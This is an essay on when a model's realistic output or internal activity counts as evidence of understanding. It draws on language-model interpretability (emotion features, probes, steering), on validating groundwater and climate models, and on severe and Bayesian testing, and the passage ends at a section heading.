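# When a model's realistic internal activity counts as evidence of understanding

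## What is claimed when a model's internal activity is called evidence of understanding?

In several sciences, researchers infer how something works from how realistic its activity looks. Neuroscientists compare the firing of simulated brain tissue with recordings from animals, and climate scientists compare their models' results for past decades with weather records. More recently, researchers have found activity inside language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that resembles concepts, emotions and plans. How much such a resemblance proves depends on the conclusion drawn from it, and people have used it to support very different conclusions.

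*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of part of a rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has 4.2 million neurons and more than 13 billion connections, and the neurons' branching shapes and electrical properties come from laboratory data. Researchers used a smaller piece of it, with about 210,000 neurons, to imitate a whisker flick by switching on some of the virtual fibres that carry touch signals into the cortex. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* reports that the resulting firing closely matches recordings from living animals.

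In the other case, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "afraid" (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). The pattern is strong when a user writes that someone is breaking into their apartment and their phone is almost dead. It also grows stronger when the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain changes from safe to dangerous and the rest of the message stays the same.

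In the rat's case, the natural candidates for having understanding are the neuroscientists, who may now understand the cortex better, whereas in the chatbot's case it is the chatbot itself.

### What researchers look at inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, a picture or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes the new list on. In the notation of Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, layer j computes

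xⱼ = σ(Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ)

where xⱼ₋₁ is the incoming list, Wⱼ and bⱼ hold the weights and constants, and σ is the simple rule. Training consists of adjusting the weights and constants, over a great many examples, until the outputs come out right. A language model is a network whose output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Its layers also contain machinery for combining information from different places in the text, but the principle is the same. No engineer writes down the procedure by which it gets its answers.

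The activations are the numbers xⱼ that the network computes as it processes an input. They differ for every sentence, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

A feature is a pattern or direction in a model's activations that researchers associate with a concept. If a layer produces several thousand numbers for each word, those numbers locate a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a feature is more active the farther the point lies in its direction. To find directions for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. For "afraid", the result is roughly how activations during frightened stories differ from activations during the rest.

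A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers train it on activations from many inputs for which they know the right answer, then test it on new ones. Li and colleagues did this with a network trained on records of Othello games, and their probes recovered the state of the board with an error rate of only 1.7%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats this result as a compelling example of the method.

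An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to see how its behaviour changes. The best-known case involves a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss at length in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model, which ordinarily replied that it had no physical form, replied that it was the bridge.

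### Who is supposed to understand what

The claim that a system understands something is about the system's relation to a subject, such as fear, Othello or a disease. In Freeborn's version, one of several, the system must have an internal model of the subject that tracks real regularities in it and supports reliable prediction. A different claim is that people investigating the system understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how networks carry out their computations, defines this kind of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it.

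A model's understanding of a subject and researchers' understanding of the model can each exist without the other. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, so if the network understood modular addition at all, it did so before they knew how it worked. The same review mentions image classifiers that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. In that case, researchers learned something true and useful about the classifiers, which is that they understand little about fish.

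*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also distinguishes the two. It holds that an AI system may have a sophisticated internal representation without any human recipient having developed a corresponding understanding, and that whether the system itself understands is a separate question. People may also want to understand the world with a language model's help, as when a biologist asks one about proteins. This is another relation, though Beckmann and Queloz accept an argument that it depends partly on how much the model understands.

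Being able to build something does not settle either claim. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with the remark that "understanding the brain means, quite literally, being able to build one" (*One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). Language models count against this as a general rule, since their developers have built them and mostly cannot say how they work. Assembling a cortex from measured cells differs from training a network because it requires knowing the parts, but knowing the parts may not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have every weight of a network to arbitrary precision and can measure or alter any activation. They compare this to a physicist who could see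 and move each atom at will. Such a physicist would still have to discover what the atoms form together.

### Looking right and working as claimed

Suppose two cars have fuel gauges. In one, a float in the tank moves the needle. The other has no float, and its needle drops a little for each mile driven. On the same commute, both gauges show the same reading all week.

Surface fidelity is agreement between a model's visible output or activity and what people observe or expect. Both gauges have it. Mechanistic adequacy means that the claimed parts and interactions produce the behaviour, to the degree the purpose requires. If the claim is that the needle responds to the fuel in the tank, only the gauge with the float is mechanistically adequate. A slow leak or siphoning off ten litres would show that the other gauge's needle does not respond to the fuel.

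The purpose matters because the mile counter is enough for a driver with a sound tank and regular habits, but not for a mechanic looking for a leak.

Activity inside a system can resemble what an investigator expects to find just as superficially as output can. Behind the second dashboard, for example, there may well be a wire whose voltage falls steadily as the tank empties. Someone who measured it for a week would take it for a fuel signal, when it actually carries a count of miles. The "afraid" pattern is, to begin with, like that wire, because it matches what an investigator would expect but may represent something else.

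### How much someone might be claiming

A researcher who finds a pattern in a model's internal activity could make any of five increasingly strong claims about it: that it looks familiar, that it carries information about fear, that it affects the model's behaviour, that it plays the role fear plays in a person, or that the model understands fear. More evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

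Researchers are making a judgement when they say that the activity looks familiar. For a pattern they label "afraid", they read the passages on which it is strongest and find them frightening. They also check which words the pattern makes more likely as output, and these include "panic" and "terror". The researchers choose the label themselves, and it can easily be too narrow or too broad. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge, but it could still have been a feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. The Anthropic team therefore also checked for specificity, and found that the feature reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present.

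One thing carries information about another when the two are statistically related, so that observing the first lets someone infer something about the second. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the examples of smoke carrying information about fire and thermometers carrying information about temperature. The Tylenol messages are evidence that a model's activity carries information in this sense. Only the number changes between messages, so a detector for frightening words could not explain the result, and the activity must reflect something about how dangerous the dose is. A probe that succeeds on new examples is also evidence of this kind. But a network's activations may contain a lot of information that the rest of the network never uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the mistake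 of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Its example is a probe that can read a concept from a network, reported as evidence that the network computes that concept.

Researchers have to intervene on the activity to show that it affects behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues added their emotion directions to the model's activations and found that its text shifted towards the corresponding emotion. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but not quite as strong as one might want, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network will change its output.

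Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a more demanding standard, which much of the later literature has taken up. On Harding's account, activity represents a property when it meets three criteria: it bears information about the property, the system uses that same information to perform its task, and the activity could at least in principle misrepresent the property. The last criterion sounds odd until one sees what it is for. Harding imagines a language model called BERT that wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This can explain the error only if something inside BERT stands for parts of speech and can get them wrong. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, without insisting that they are necessary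 and sufficient, and applies them to components of a system. A component that represents nouns is not yet a system that knows what a noun is. (Machine-learning papers often call any internal state whatever a "representation", which causes some confusion.)

A state that plays the role of a named mental state has to do more than this. Fear in a person arises from danger to that person, outlasts the moment, draws attention to the threat and competes with other motives. A claim that a language model is afraid, even in a purely functional sense, needs evidence of similar links. For belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out some of the requirements. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond to two of Harding's criteria. The others are coherence, which means that the system does not treat a statement and its denial as both true, and uniformity, which means that it encodes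 truth in the same way across different subjects. For fear, the evidence so far is partial. The "afraid" pattern follows whichever emotion matters to the text at that point, including the emotions of a character in a story, and a reader can follow a character's terror without being frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply any felt experience.

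The claim that a system understands is about the whole system and a whole subject. A model that understood the danger of an overdose would connect the dose with the liver, the hours since it was taken and the advice to call for help. Finding one pattern that tracks danger is little evidence that those connections exist. There is also no agreement on what further evidence to require. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that disputes over whether AI systems understand often come more from different assumptions about the criteria than from different readings of the evidence.

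Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that people who rely on AI systems still need the word "understanding". A doctor with a puzzling patient and a diagnosis from an AI model needs to know whether to trust that diagnosis. She can't judge this from the model's 95% score on a medical benchmark, since a model can reach such a score largely through shortcuts, and she consulted it because the case was unusual. She has to ask about the process that produced the diagnosis, and if she asks whether that process is sensitive to what causes the disease, she is asking about understanding, even if she doesn't use the word.

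### What is the model, and what is it a model of?

The word "model" has so far covered several different things. The rat simulation is a model in the ordinary scientific sense, meaning that it represents something in nature, called its target. Its target is a rat's cortex, and a climate model's target is the Earth's climate. Scientists wrote the equations for both models themselves, and the open question is whether the target works the way the equations describe.

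A language model is also supposed to be a model of something, though what it models is less obvious. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers construct, rather than the structure of language or, directly, the world. Whether or not this is right, it doesn't concern a researcher studying the "afraid" pattern, who treats the network as the target to be modeled, as a neuroscientist treats the rat's cortex. Here, the model is the researcher's explanation of the network, such as the claim that this direction stands for fear and makes the reply more urgent.

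*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description from which people can work out answers to chosen questions about the network. Some questions are about what the network does on ordinary inputs. Others are about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone forced a certain activation to a certain value. The error of an explanation e is then

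L(e) = the average, over the chosen questions q, of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. An explanation can score perfectly on questions about ordinary inputs and badly on questions about interventions, much as the mile counter would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar line between behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and network give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps in the explanation also match the activations at each layer. This is close to the difference between surface fidelity and mechanistic adequacy, applied to the explanation.

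Researchers need to validate their explanation of the activations. The activations themselves are what the network computed, so they cannot be unrealistic. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, test the hypotheses, and revise the parts or the hypotheses when a test fails.

A network may contain something like a model of something in the world, as the Othello network seems to contain a model of the board. Researchers then need to check both whether their explanation matches the network and whether the network's model matches the world, since one can be true without the other. If BERT really does misclassify "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher who says so has explained the network correctly, even though the network's model of English is inaccurate.

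## What does a simulation's match with observations prove?

Researchers usually check a model by comparing its output with measurements of the system it represents. Such comparisons mattered a great deal in the early 1990s at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury nuclear waste. Nobody could wait centuries to find out whether the waste would reach the groundwater, so scientists simulated what would happen. The Department of Energy wanted these simulations validated, which it defined as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that no comparison with measurements can establish this, for groundwater or for any other natural system.

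### Why a match does not show that a model is true

To verify something, taken literally, is to show that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues think this is possible only in closed systems, and that only purely formal systems, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, are closed. In what they call an open system, factors that a statement leaves out can change the outcome. In their example, a colleague says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and work on her paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. She had stated her plans honestly but left out what could upset them.

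A groundwater model is open in several ways. It needs a figure for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but hydrologists have measurements only from the places where they have drilled. Each measurement covers a much smaller volume than one block of the model, which can be kilometres across, and nobody knows exactly how to scale the measurements up. The data also contain assumptions. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the surrounding water, although many rocks show signs that they haven't. More drilling would help only up to a point, because closely spaced holes change how water moves through the rock.

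Any prediction therefore tests the main hypothesis together with these extra assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but it may be impossible to tell which. If it succeeds, the modeller is in some ways worse off, because other combinations of hypothesis and assumptions could have given the same output. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well. For example, before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they knew of related animals in Africa and South America, which either continental drift or vanished land bridges could explain. Two mistaken assumptions in one model can also cancel out, and these compensating errors often can't be detected from the output.

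A simulation's match with observations does not prove that the model is true. If the model is true, the wells will show the predicted levels, but inferring from those levels that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, if a colleague stays home with her paper whenever it rains, finding her there does not prove that it is raining, because she may have stayed home for another reason.

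Matches are also easier to get than they look. Hydrologists calibrate a model by adjusting the unknown properties of the rock until it reproduces the measured water levels. Some hold back part of the data for a second comparison, but according to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails that too, and the modellers adjust it again, which turns the second comparison into more calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Five is a small sample, but people had already called these models validated.

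Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a match confirms a model to a degree, and more so when the matching observations are numerous and varied. It is hard to say how far this differs from what other modellers believed, because they used terms like "validation" so inconsistently. Rykiel (1996) found some ecologists describing validation as essential, some describing it as impossible, and some who held that models can only be invalidated. The 1994 argument by Oreskes and colleagues is compatible with calling a model "validated" if that just means "good enough for the job", but not with treating a good match as proof that the processes in the model are the ones at work in the ground.

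Oreskes and colleagues suggest in passing that the same holds for many artificial intelligence models. For a researcher trying to explain a neural network, part of the argument lapses. With every weight and activation open to inspection, there is no equivalent of the undrilled rock. But two explanations of a network can still predict the same behaviour, and it is still a fallacy to infer that one of them is true because its predictions came out right. (Whether experiments on the network can single out one explanation is a matter of dispute.)

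### Solving the equations and choosing them

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" more narrowly. Verification means checking whether the computer has solved the model's equations correctly, and validation means checking whether those equations represent the target well enough for the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) divides verification into two tasks. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended procedure, and solution verification checks that the procedure's output is close to the equations' true solution. Programmers verify solutions by trying cases whose exact solution they know, or by rerunning the simulation in smaller steps to see whether the answer stops changing much. To validate a model, they mostly compare its output with observations.

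In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) hold that engineers can verify a simulation with high confidence and that validation is the main obstacle. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss rely on a similar division when they argue that simulation raises no new problems about knowledge. They say that one half is mathematics and the other is the old question of whether a model suits its target.

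Eric Winsberg, another philosopher of science, replies that in practice the two halves, checking the equations and checking how the computer solves them, can't be separated. For example, suppose a cup of coffee is 60 degrees warmer than the room and cools at a rate of 10% of the remaining difference per minute. After five minutes the true difference is 36.4 degrees. A crude simulation that moves in five-minute steps applies the starting rate to the whole five minutes and gets 30. So the programmer lowers the rate to 7.87%. The simulation now gives 36.4 degrees after five minutes, 22.1 after ten, and the right answer at every later step, even though its equation contains the wrong rate and the computer solves it badly. If the programmer then keeps that rate and switches to one-minute steps, the computer solves the equation more accurately, but the match gets worse, with 39.8 degrees after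 five minutes.

According to Winsberg, real simulations are often like this. Modellers choose equations partly for what a computer can handle, and sometimes because they offset the errors of calculating in steps. Nobody has validated such equations on their own, and solving them more exactly may not improve the simulation. A match then supports the equations and method together. Winsberg's argument doesn't require dropping the distinction between verification and validation, and I would keep it, because rerunning the coffee simulation in smaller steps is a verification test and exposes the wrong rate.

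### Why nobody can simply check the calculation

A person can go through every step of the coffee example by hand, but nobody can do that for a climate model or a simulated cortex. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could not come to know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

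Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. This definition is more useful for neural networks, because their numbers are easy to get but hard to understand.

One response to opacity is to rely on a method's record. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in trusting a simulation they cannot see inside if the process behind it mostly gives true results. They count the methods used to test it and the competence of the experts who built it as signs of reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramón Alvarado objects that judging whether a technical device is reliable requires knowing where its errors come from. John Symons and Jack Horner add that errors in software aren't randomly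 distributed, so a sample of successful runs may be weak evidence about the rest. A good record is a much stronger reason to trust more outputs of the same kind than to believe a particular account of how the system produces them.

### Adequacy for purpose

Oreskes and colleagues allowed that a match confirms a model to some degree. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks even this is a mistake. Scientists usually know from the start that a model is false as a complete description, because they have deliberately simplified it and left things out, so there is little point in collecting evidence that the description is true. Treating a good match as support for the whole model is also risky, because people will then trust its other results, including ones that depend on the simplifications. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, calls this "confidence creep".

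Parker proposes instead to test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. Parker (2009), *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, had already proposed this for climate models, and the later paper works out what adequacy means. A model is adequate on a single occasion if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that come with hurricanes. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for that use if they are very likely to get this right whenever they follow their usual procedure in ordinary conditions. A single lucky forecast would make it adequate only on that occasion. Fitness for purpose, unlike adequacy,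 comes in degrees, and a model is fitter if it reliably achieves a more demanding version of the goal.

Whether a model is adequate depends on how it relates to the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. A very accurate set of equations can still fail as an explanation because it is too complex for its users to understand. A forecasting model can fail because one of its simplifications magnifies the usual errors in the starting data, but the same model might do well with a better method of estimating those data.

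Evidence that a model is adequate can come from how it is built or how it performs. A climate model without ocean currents, for example, can't show how currents will change. Engineers can directly test whether a model predicts a wind farm's output closely enough by comparing a sample of its predictions with the power produced. Scientists don't want to test a model of a nuclear accident that way, so they check how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. Success in those tests may mean little if the ground was flat and the reactor stands among hills.

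Judging whether a model is adequate differs from judging how accurately it represents its target. An investigator can check accuracy one aspect at a time, but a large error in one part of a model may not count against its adequacy if another part offsets it. An accurate model should fit good observations in every test, while an adequate one may fit well under one procedure and less well under a slightly different one. It is also often unclear how well the parts of an adequate model should fit. If the goal is prediction, the errors in the contributing quantities might all be small, or they might be large and cancel out. An evaluator has to assume one or the other to learn much from comparing those quantities with observations.

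But the goal can include a condition on how the model succeeds. Parker mentions the goal of predicting an event for roughly the right reasons, which means taking account of the main factors that determine it. A model whose errors cancel out could be adequate for prediction alone but not for this goal. Mechanistic adequacy is adequacy for a goal that includes such a condition.

Parker answers several objections. Joel Katzav, a philosopher who writes on climate models, argues that evaluators usually cannot tell whether such a model is adequate for predicting long-term change to within a set margin, and that they should instead ask whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to test. Another objection is that some scientists want only an accurate representation. She says that this can be a purpose too. A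 third is that she is blaming an excellent model for its user's failings. She answers that she is calling the model inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to change the method and keep the model. The last objection is that she gives ease of use as much weight as accuracy. Parker grants that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but points out that a model too slow or complicated to use can keep scientists from reaching their goal, just as an inaccurate one can.

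I'm least comfortable with the reply to Katzav, because it lets people weaken the purpose until the model passes. Oreskes and colleagues had seen a similar problem at Yucca Mountain, where one group called a model adequate if it could be used to show compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. It helps to state the purpose and the required performance before looking at the results, as some engineers do.

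### When a match is good evidence

Parker leaves open how to weigh the evidence for adequacy, and suggests that two approaches from the philosophy of statistics might help. One of them is severe testing. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with certain data if

1. the data agree with H, and
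2. the test would very probably have produced a worse agreement if H were false.

Their example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would almost never score so high. The same score on an easy exam would be much weaker evidence. Severity is a property of the whole test, including the claim drawn from it. The week of commuting was not a severe test of the fuel gauges, but siphoning off ten litres would have been.

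In earlier work, Parker complained that evaluating simulations too often means just comparing their output with observations, without asking how likely the agreement would be if the hypothesis were false. The other approach is Bayesian. It assigns the hypothesis a probability, then revises it according to how probable the data are under the hypothesis and under its rivals.

Suppose hydrologists are studying two sites. At each, they think there is a 20% chance that water travels mainly through cracks in the rock (H) and an 80% chance that it seeps through the sandstone itself (R). To keep things simple, there are no other possibilities. At both sites, the crack model matches the water levels in twenty wells to within half a metre. Call this match D, and say that it had a 90% chance of occurring if H is true. Bayes's theorem gives the revised probability of H:

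P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / [P(H) × P(D | H) + P(R) × P(D | R)]

At the first site the sandstone is dense. If water had to seep through it, the levels would almost certainly be several metres higher, so the chance of the match under R is only 5%. The match raises the probability of H from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. At the second site the sandstone is loose, and a seepage model predicts nearly the same levels as the crack model. The chance of the match under R is therefore 85%, and the match raises the probability of H only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.68), or about 21%. The crack model fits equally well at both sites, but the match at the second is almost no evidence for cracks.

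Water levels from twenty more wells at the second site would hardly help if both models predicted them too. A dye test might help. If dye poured into one well has a 90% chance of turning up in another within a week when there are cracks, and a 2% chance when there are none, its arrival would raise the probability of cracks from 21% to about 92%. Varied observations confirm more than numerous ones partly because rival models are more likely to make different predictions about a new kind of observation.

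The two approaches differ. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, insists that a well-tested claim is not the same as a highly probable one, and a Bayesian can give a high probability to a claim that nobody has tested. But *Statistical science and philosophy of science* (2014) proposes a minimal rule that both sides can presumably accept: agreement is no evidence for a claim if the test would probably have produced equally good agreement were the claim false. This was the case at the second site, so the agreement there is no evidence for the claim.

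Both approaches also need some idea of what would happen if the hypothesis were false, but the correct alternative may be one that nobody has thought of. Newton's theory of gravity passed tests for two centuries, but nearly all of them would have had the same results under general relativity, which replaced it. So they weren't severe tests of Newton's theory as a whole. Many were severe tests of the narrower claim that the theory predicts the positions of the planets to within a small error, and that claim still holds.

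## How do climate scientists check that a model is right for the right reasons?

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Much of this calculation uses well-established physics. But the boxes are often around a hundred kilometres wide, so most clouds are far too small to represent individually. Modellers therefore write a formula, called a parameterization, for the combined effect of the clouds in a box. These formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it.

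Tuning means changing a model, usually by adjusting such numbers, until its results have some property that the modellers want. All current climate models need it. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) write in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* that an untuned model would drift away from the observed climate. But tuning, like the hydrologists' calibration, makes a good match with past measurements less informative.

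### Two errors that cancel

Two human influences had large and opposite effects on temperature in the twentieth century. Greenhouse gases trapped heat, while aerosols, small particles from burning coal and other fuels, cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Scientists express each influence as a forcing, the change it makes to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. They know the greenhouse forcing fairly well but the aerosol forcing poorly. They are also unsure of the climate's sensitivity, which is how much the Earth warms for a given forcing.

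In a very simple model,

warming = (greenhouse forcing − aerosol cooling) × sensitivity

Suppose that greenhouse forcing has so far reached 2.0. One team puts aerosol cooling at 0.4 and sensitivity at 0.5 °C per unit of forcing. Another team puts them at 1.2 and 1.0. (All these numbers are invented.) Their models give

(2.0 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.8 °C

(2.0 − 1.2) × 1.0 = 0.8 °C

If the Earth has warmed by 0.8 °C, both models match that warming exactly, even though at least one team has made two mistakes that cancel out. If greenhouse forcing then rises to 4.0 and clean-air laws get rid of the aerosols, the first model predicts 2.0 °C of warming. The second predicts 4.0 °C, because aerosol cooling no longer offsets its high sensitivity.

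Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found this pattern in real models. Total human forcing in their twentieth-century simulations differed by a factor of two, largely because aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have weaker total forcing, so models with very different sensitivities could all reproduce the observed warming.

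Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, found the same tendency in the next generation of models, although the correlation was only about −0.5. He thought it was unlikely to be due to chance. It could arise without anyone cheating. A team whose model warms too much might choose a different set of aerosol data, and a team with a good match might put off adding an uncertain effect that would spoil it. Only 7 of the 23 models included the main way in which aerosols cool the Earth by altering clouds. Using a simpler model, Knutti calculated that an extra 0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol cooling would spoil the match. To restore it through sensitivity alone, the models would have to warm by at least 2 °C more for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

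Knutti was less troubled by this than some of his colleagues. He thought past warming constrains the models by ruling out some combinations of sensitivity and aerosol forcing. The remaining combinations give different futures, so a good match with the past need not hide the uncertainty. He also calculated that removing the correlation would not make projections for 2100 much more uncertain. But he accepted that the match is not independent verification. The case that people caused the warming relies more on the warming's pattern across the globe and over time, which natural influences can't reproduce even if scientists inflate their strength.

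Mauritsen and Roeckner give an unusually frank account of tuning a model to past warming. Their group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg had corrected several programming errors in how its model handled clouds and energy. The corrected model warmed by about 7 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, a figure known as its sensitivity. This was twice the sensitivity of its predecessor, which had already warmed more than the real world. The group did not want to put the errors back, so they aimed to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C by tuning. Because a full test of sensitivity takes weeks or months, they instead ran the atmosphere alone overnight, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and estimated sensitivity from the change in the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation. Making shallow clouds mix faster with the surrounding air helped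 most. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C and followed the observed warming closely.

This match shows that the tuning worked, but it is little evidence that the model simulates clouds correctly. The team did not constrain the individual cloud effects and warns that they may differ from independent estimates. One of the adjusted numbers also controlled how much rain fell on tropical land in the model, and the team didn't know why.

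It is hard to know how often modellers use twentieth-century warming as a target when developing a model. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35% called it an important target and 30% said they would not consider it at all.

### Checks that are harder to pass by accident

One remedy is to check when the warming happened as well as how much there was. Aerosol cooling increased until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Suppose that in the invented example, greenhouse forcing was 1.0 in 1970 and aerosol cooling had already reached its present level. The low-sensitivity model then gives 0.3 °C of warming by 1970 and another 0.5 °C since. The high-sensitivity model gives 0.2 °C of cooling by 1970 and 1.0 °C of warming since. Both give 0.8 °C of warming over the whole period, but scientists could distinguish them using a thermometer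 record from 1970. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New study determines Earth's climate sensitivity from recent global warming* describes a study that uses the same idea to estimate the real Earth's sensitivity, by considering only the warming since 1970.

Mauritsen and Roeckner found that a simplified version of their own model, with a sensitivity of 7 °C, warmed about 0.5 °C too much. When they raised aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre, the total warming came out right, but the years from the 1960s to the early 2000s were too cold. Checking the timing does not catch every compensating error, though. The geographical pattern of ocean warming also affects how much heat escapes to space, and exaggerating this effect could reduce a model's past warming while keeping the timing realistic.

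Scientists also test models against data that were not used to tune them. Ice ages are useful because they were so different from the present, although scientists know their temperatures only indirectly, from evidence such as sediments. It can be hard to tell whether data really had no influence on tuning, because everyone who builds a climate model knows roughly how the climate has changed. Knutti notes that this knowledge may influence their choices without their realising it.

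Modellers can't tune a model to measurements that don't exist yet. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. The average skill score across the projections was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. These results are impressive, particularly for the projections from the early 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

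A projection can also fail because its emissions scenario was wrong, even if its physics was right. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing, and 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on this measure. The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. The scenario they considered most plausible had about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore roughly 20% too high, which is within the uncertainty.

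The same measure showed that some of the successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing instantly. This ignores the heat the oceans absorb, so the models warmed too much per unit of forcing. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. In at least four of them, the two errors roughly cancelled and the projected temperatures were about right. Wallace Broecker, whose model was one of the four, published an article in 2017 about climate predictions that are right for the wrong reasons.

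This check depends on knowing what the real forcing was. In the invented example, a good measurement of aerosol cooling would show which model was wrong, but aerosol cooling is the forcing scientists know least about. Such wide uncertainty also makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. For example, a 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe has a skill score of 0.51 per unit of forcing, with an uncertainty range from −0.11 to 0.94. A model could also get the global average right and still be wrong about rainfall or regional climate. Models are also usually obsolete by the time enough years have passed to score them.

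In process-level diagnosis, scientists study how a model simulates one process, such as the formation of low clouds over the sea, and compare it with observations of that process. This makes them less likely to miss an error in the clouds that an error in the aerosols cancels out. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one success. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, could not say whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. Modellers then improved their formulas for low clouds, for example by including the turbulence created as cloud tops lose heat. Partly because of this work, the IPCC had high confidence in its 2021 report that changes in clouds would, overall, add to warming. But a model that simulates today's clouds well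 may still get their response to warming wrong.

### Comparing models with one another

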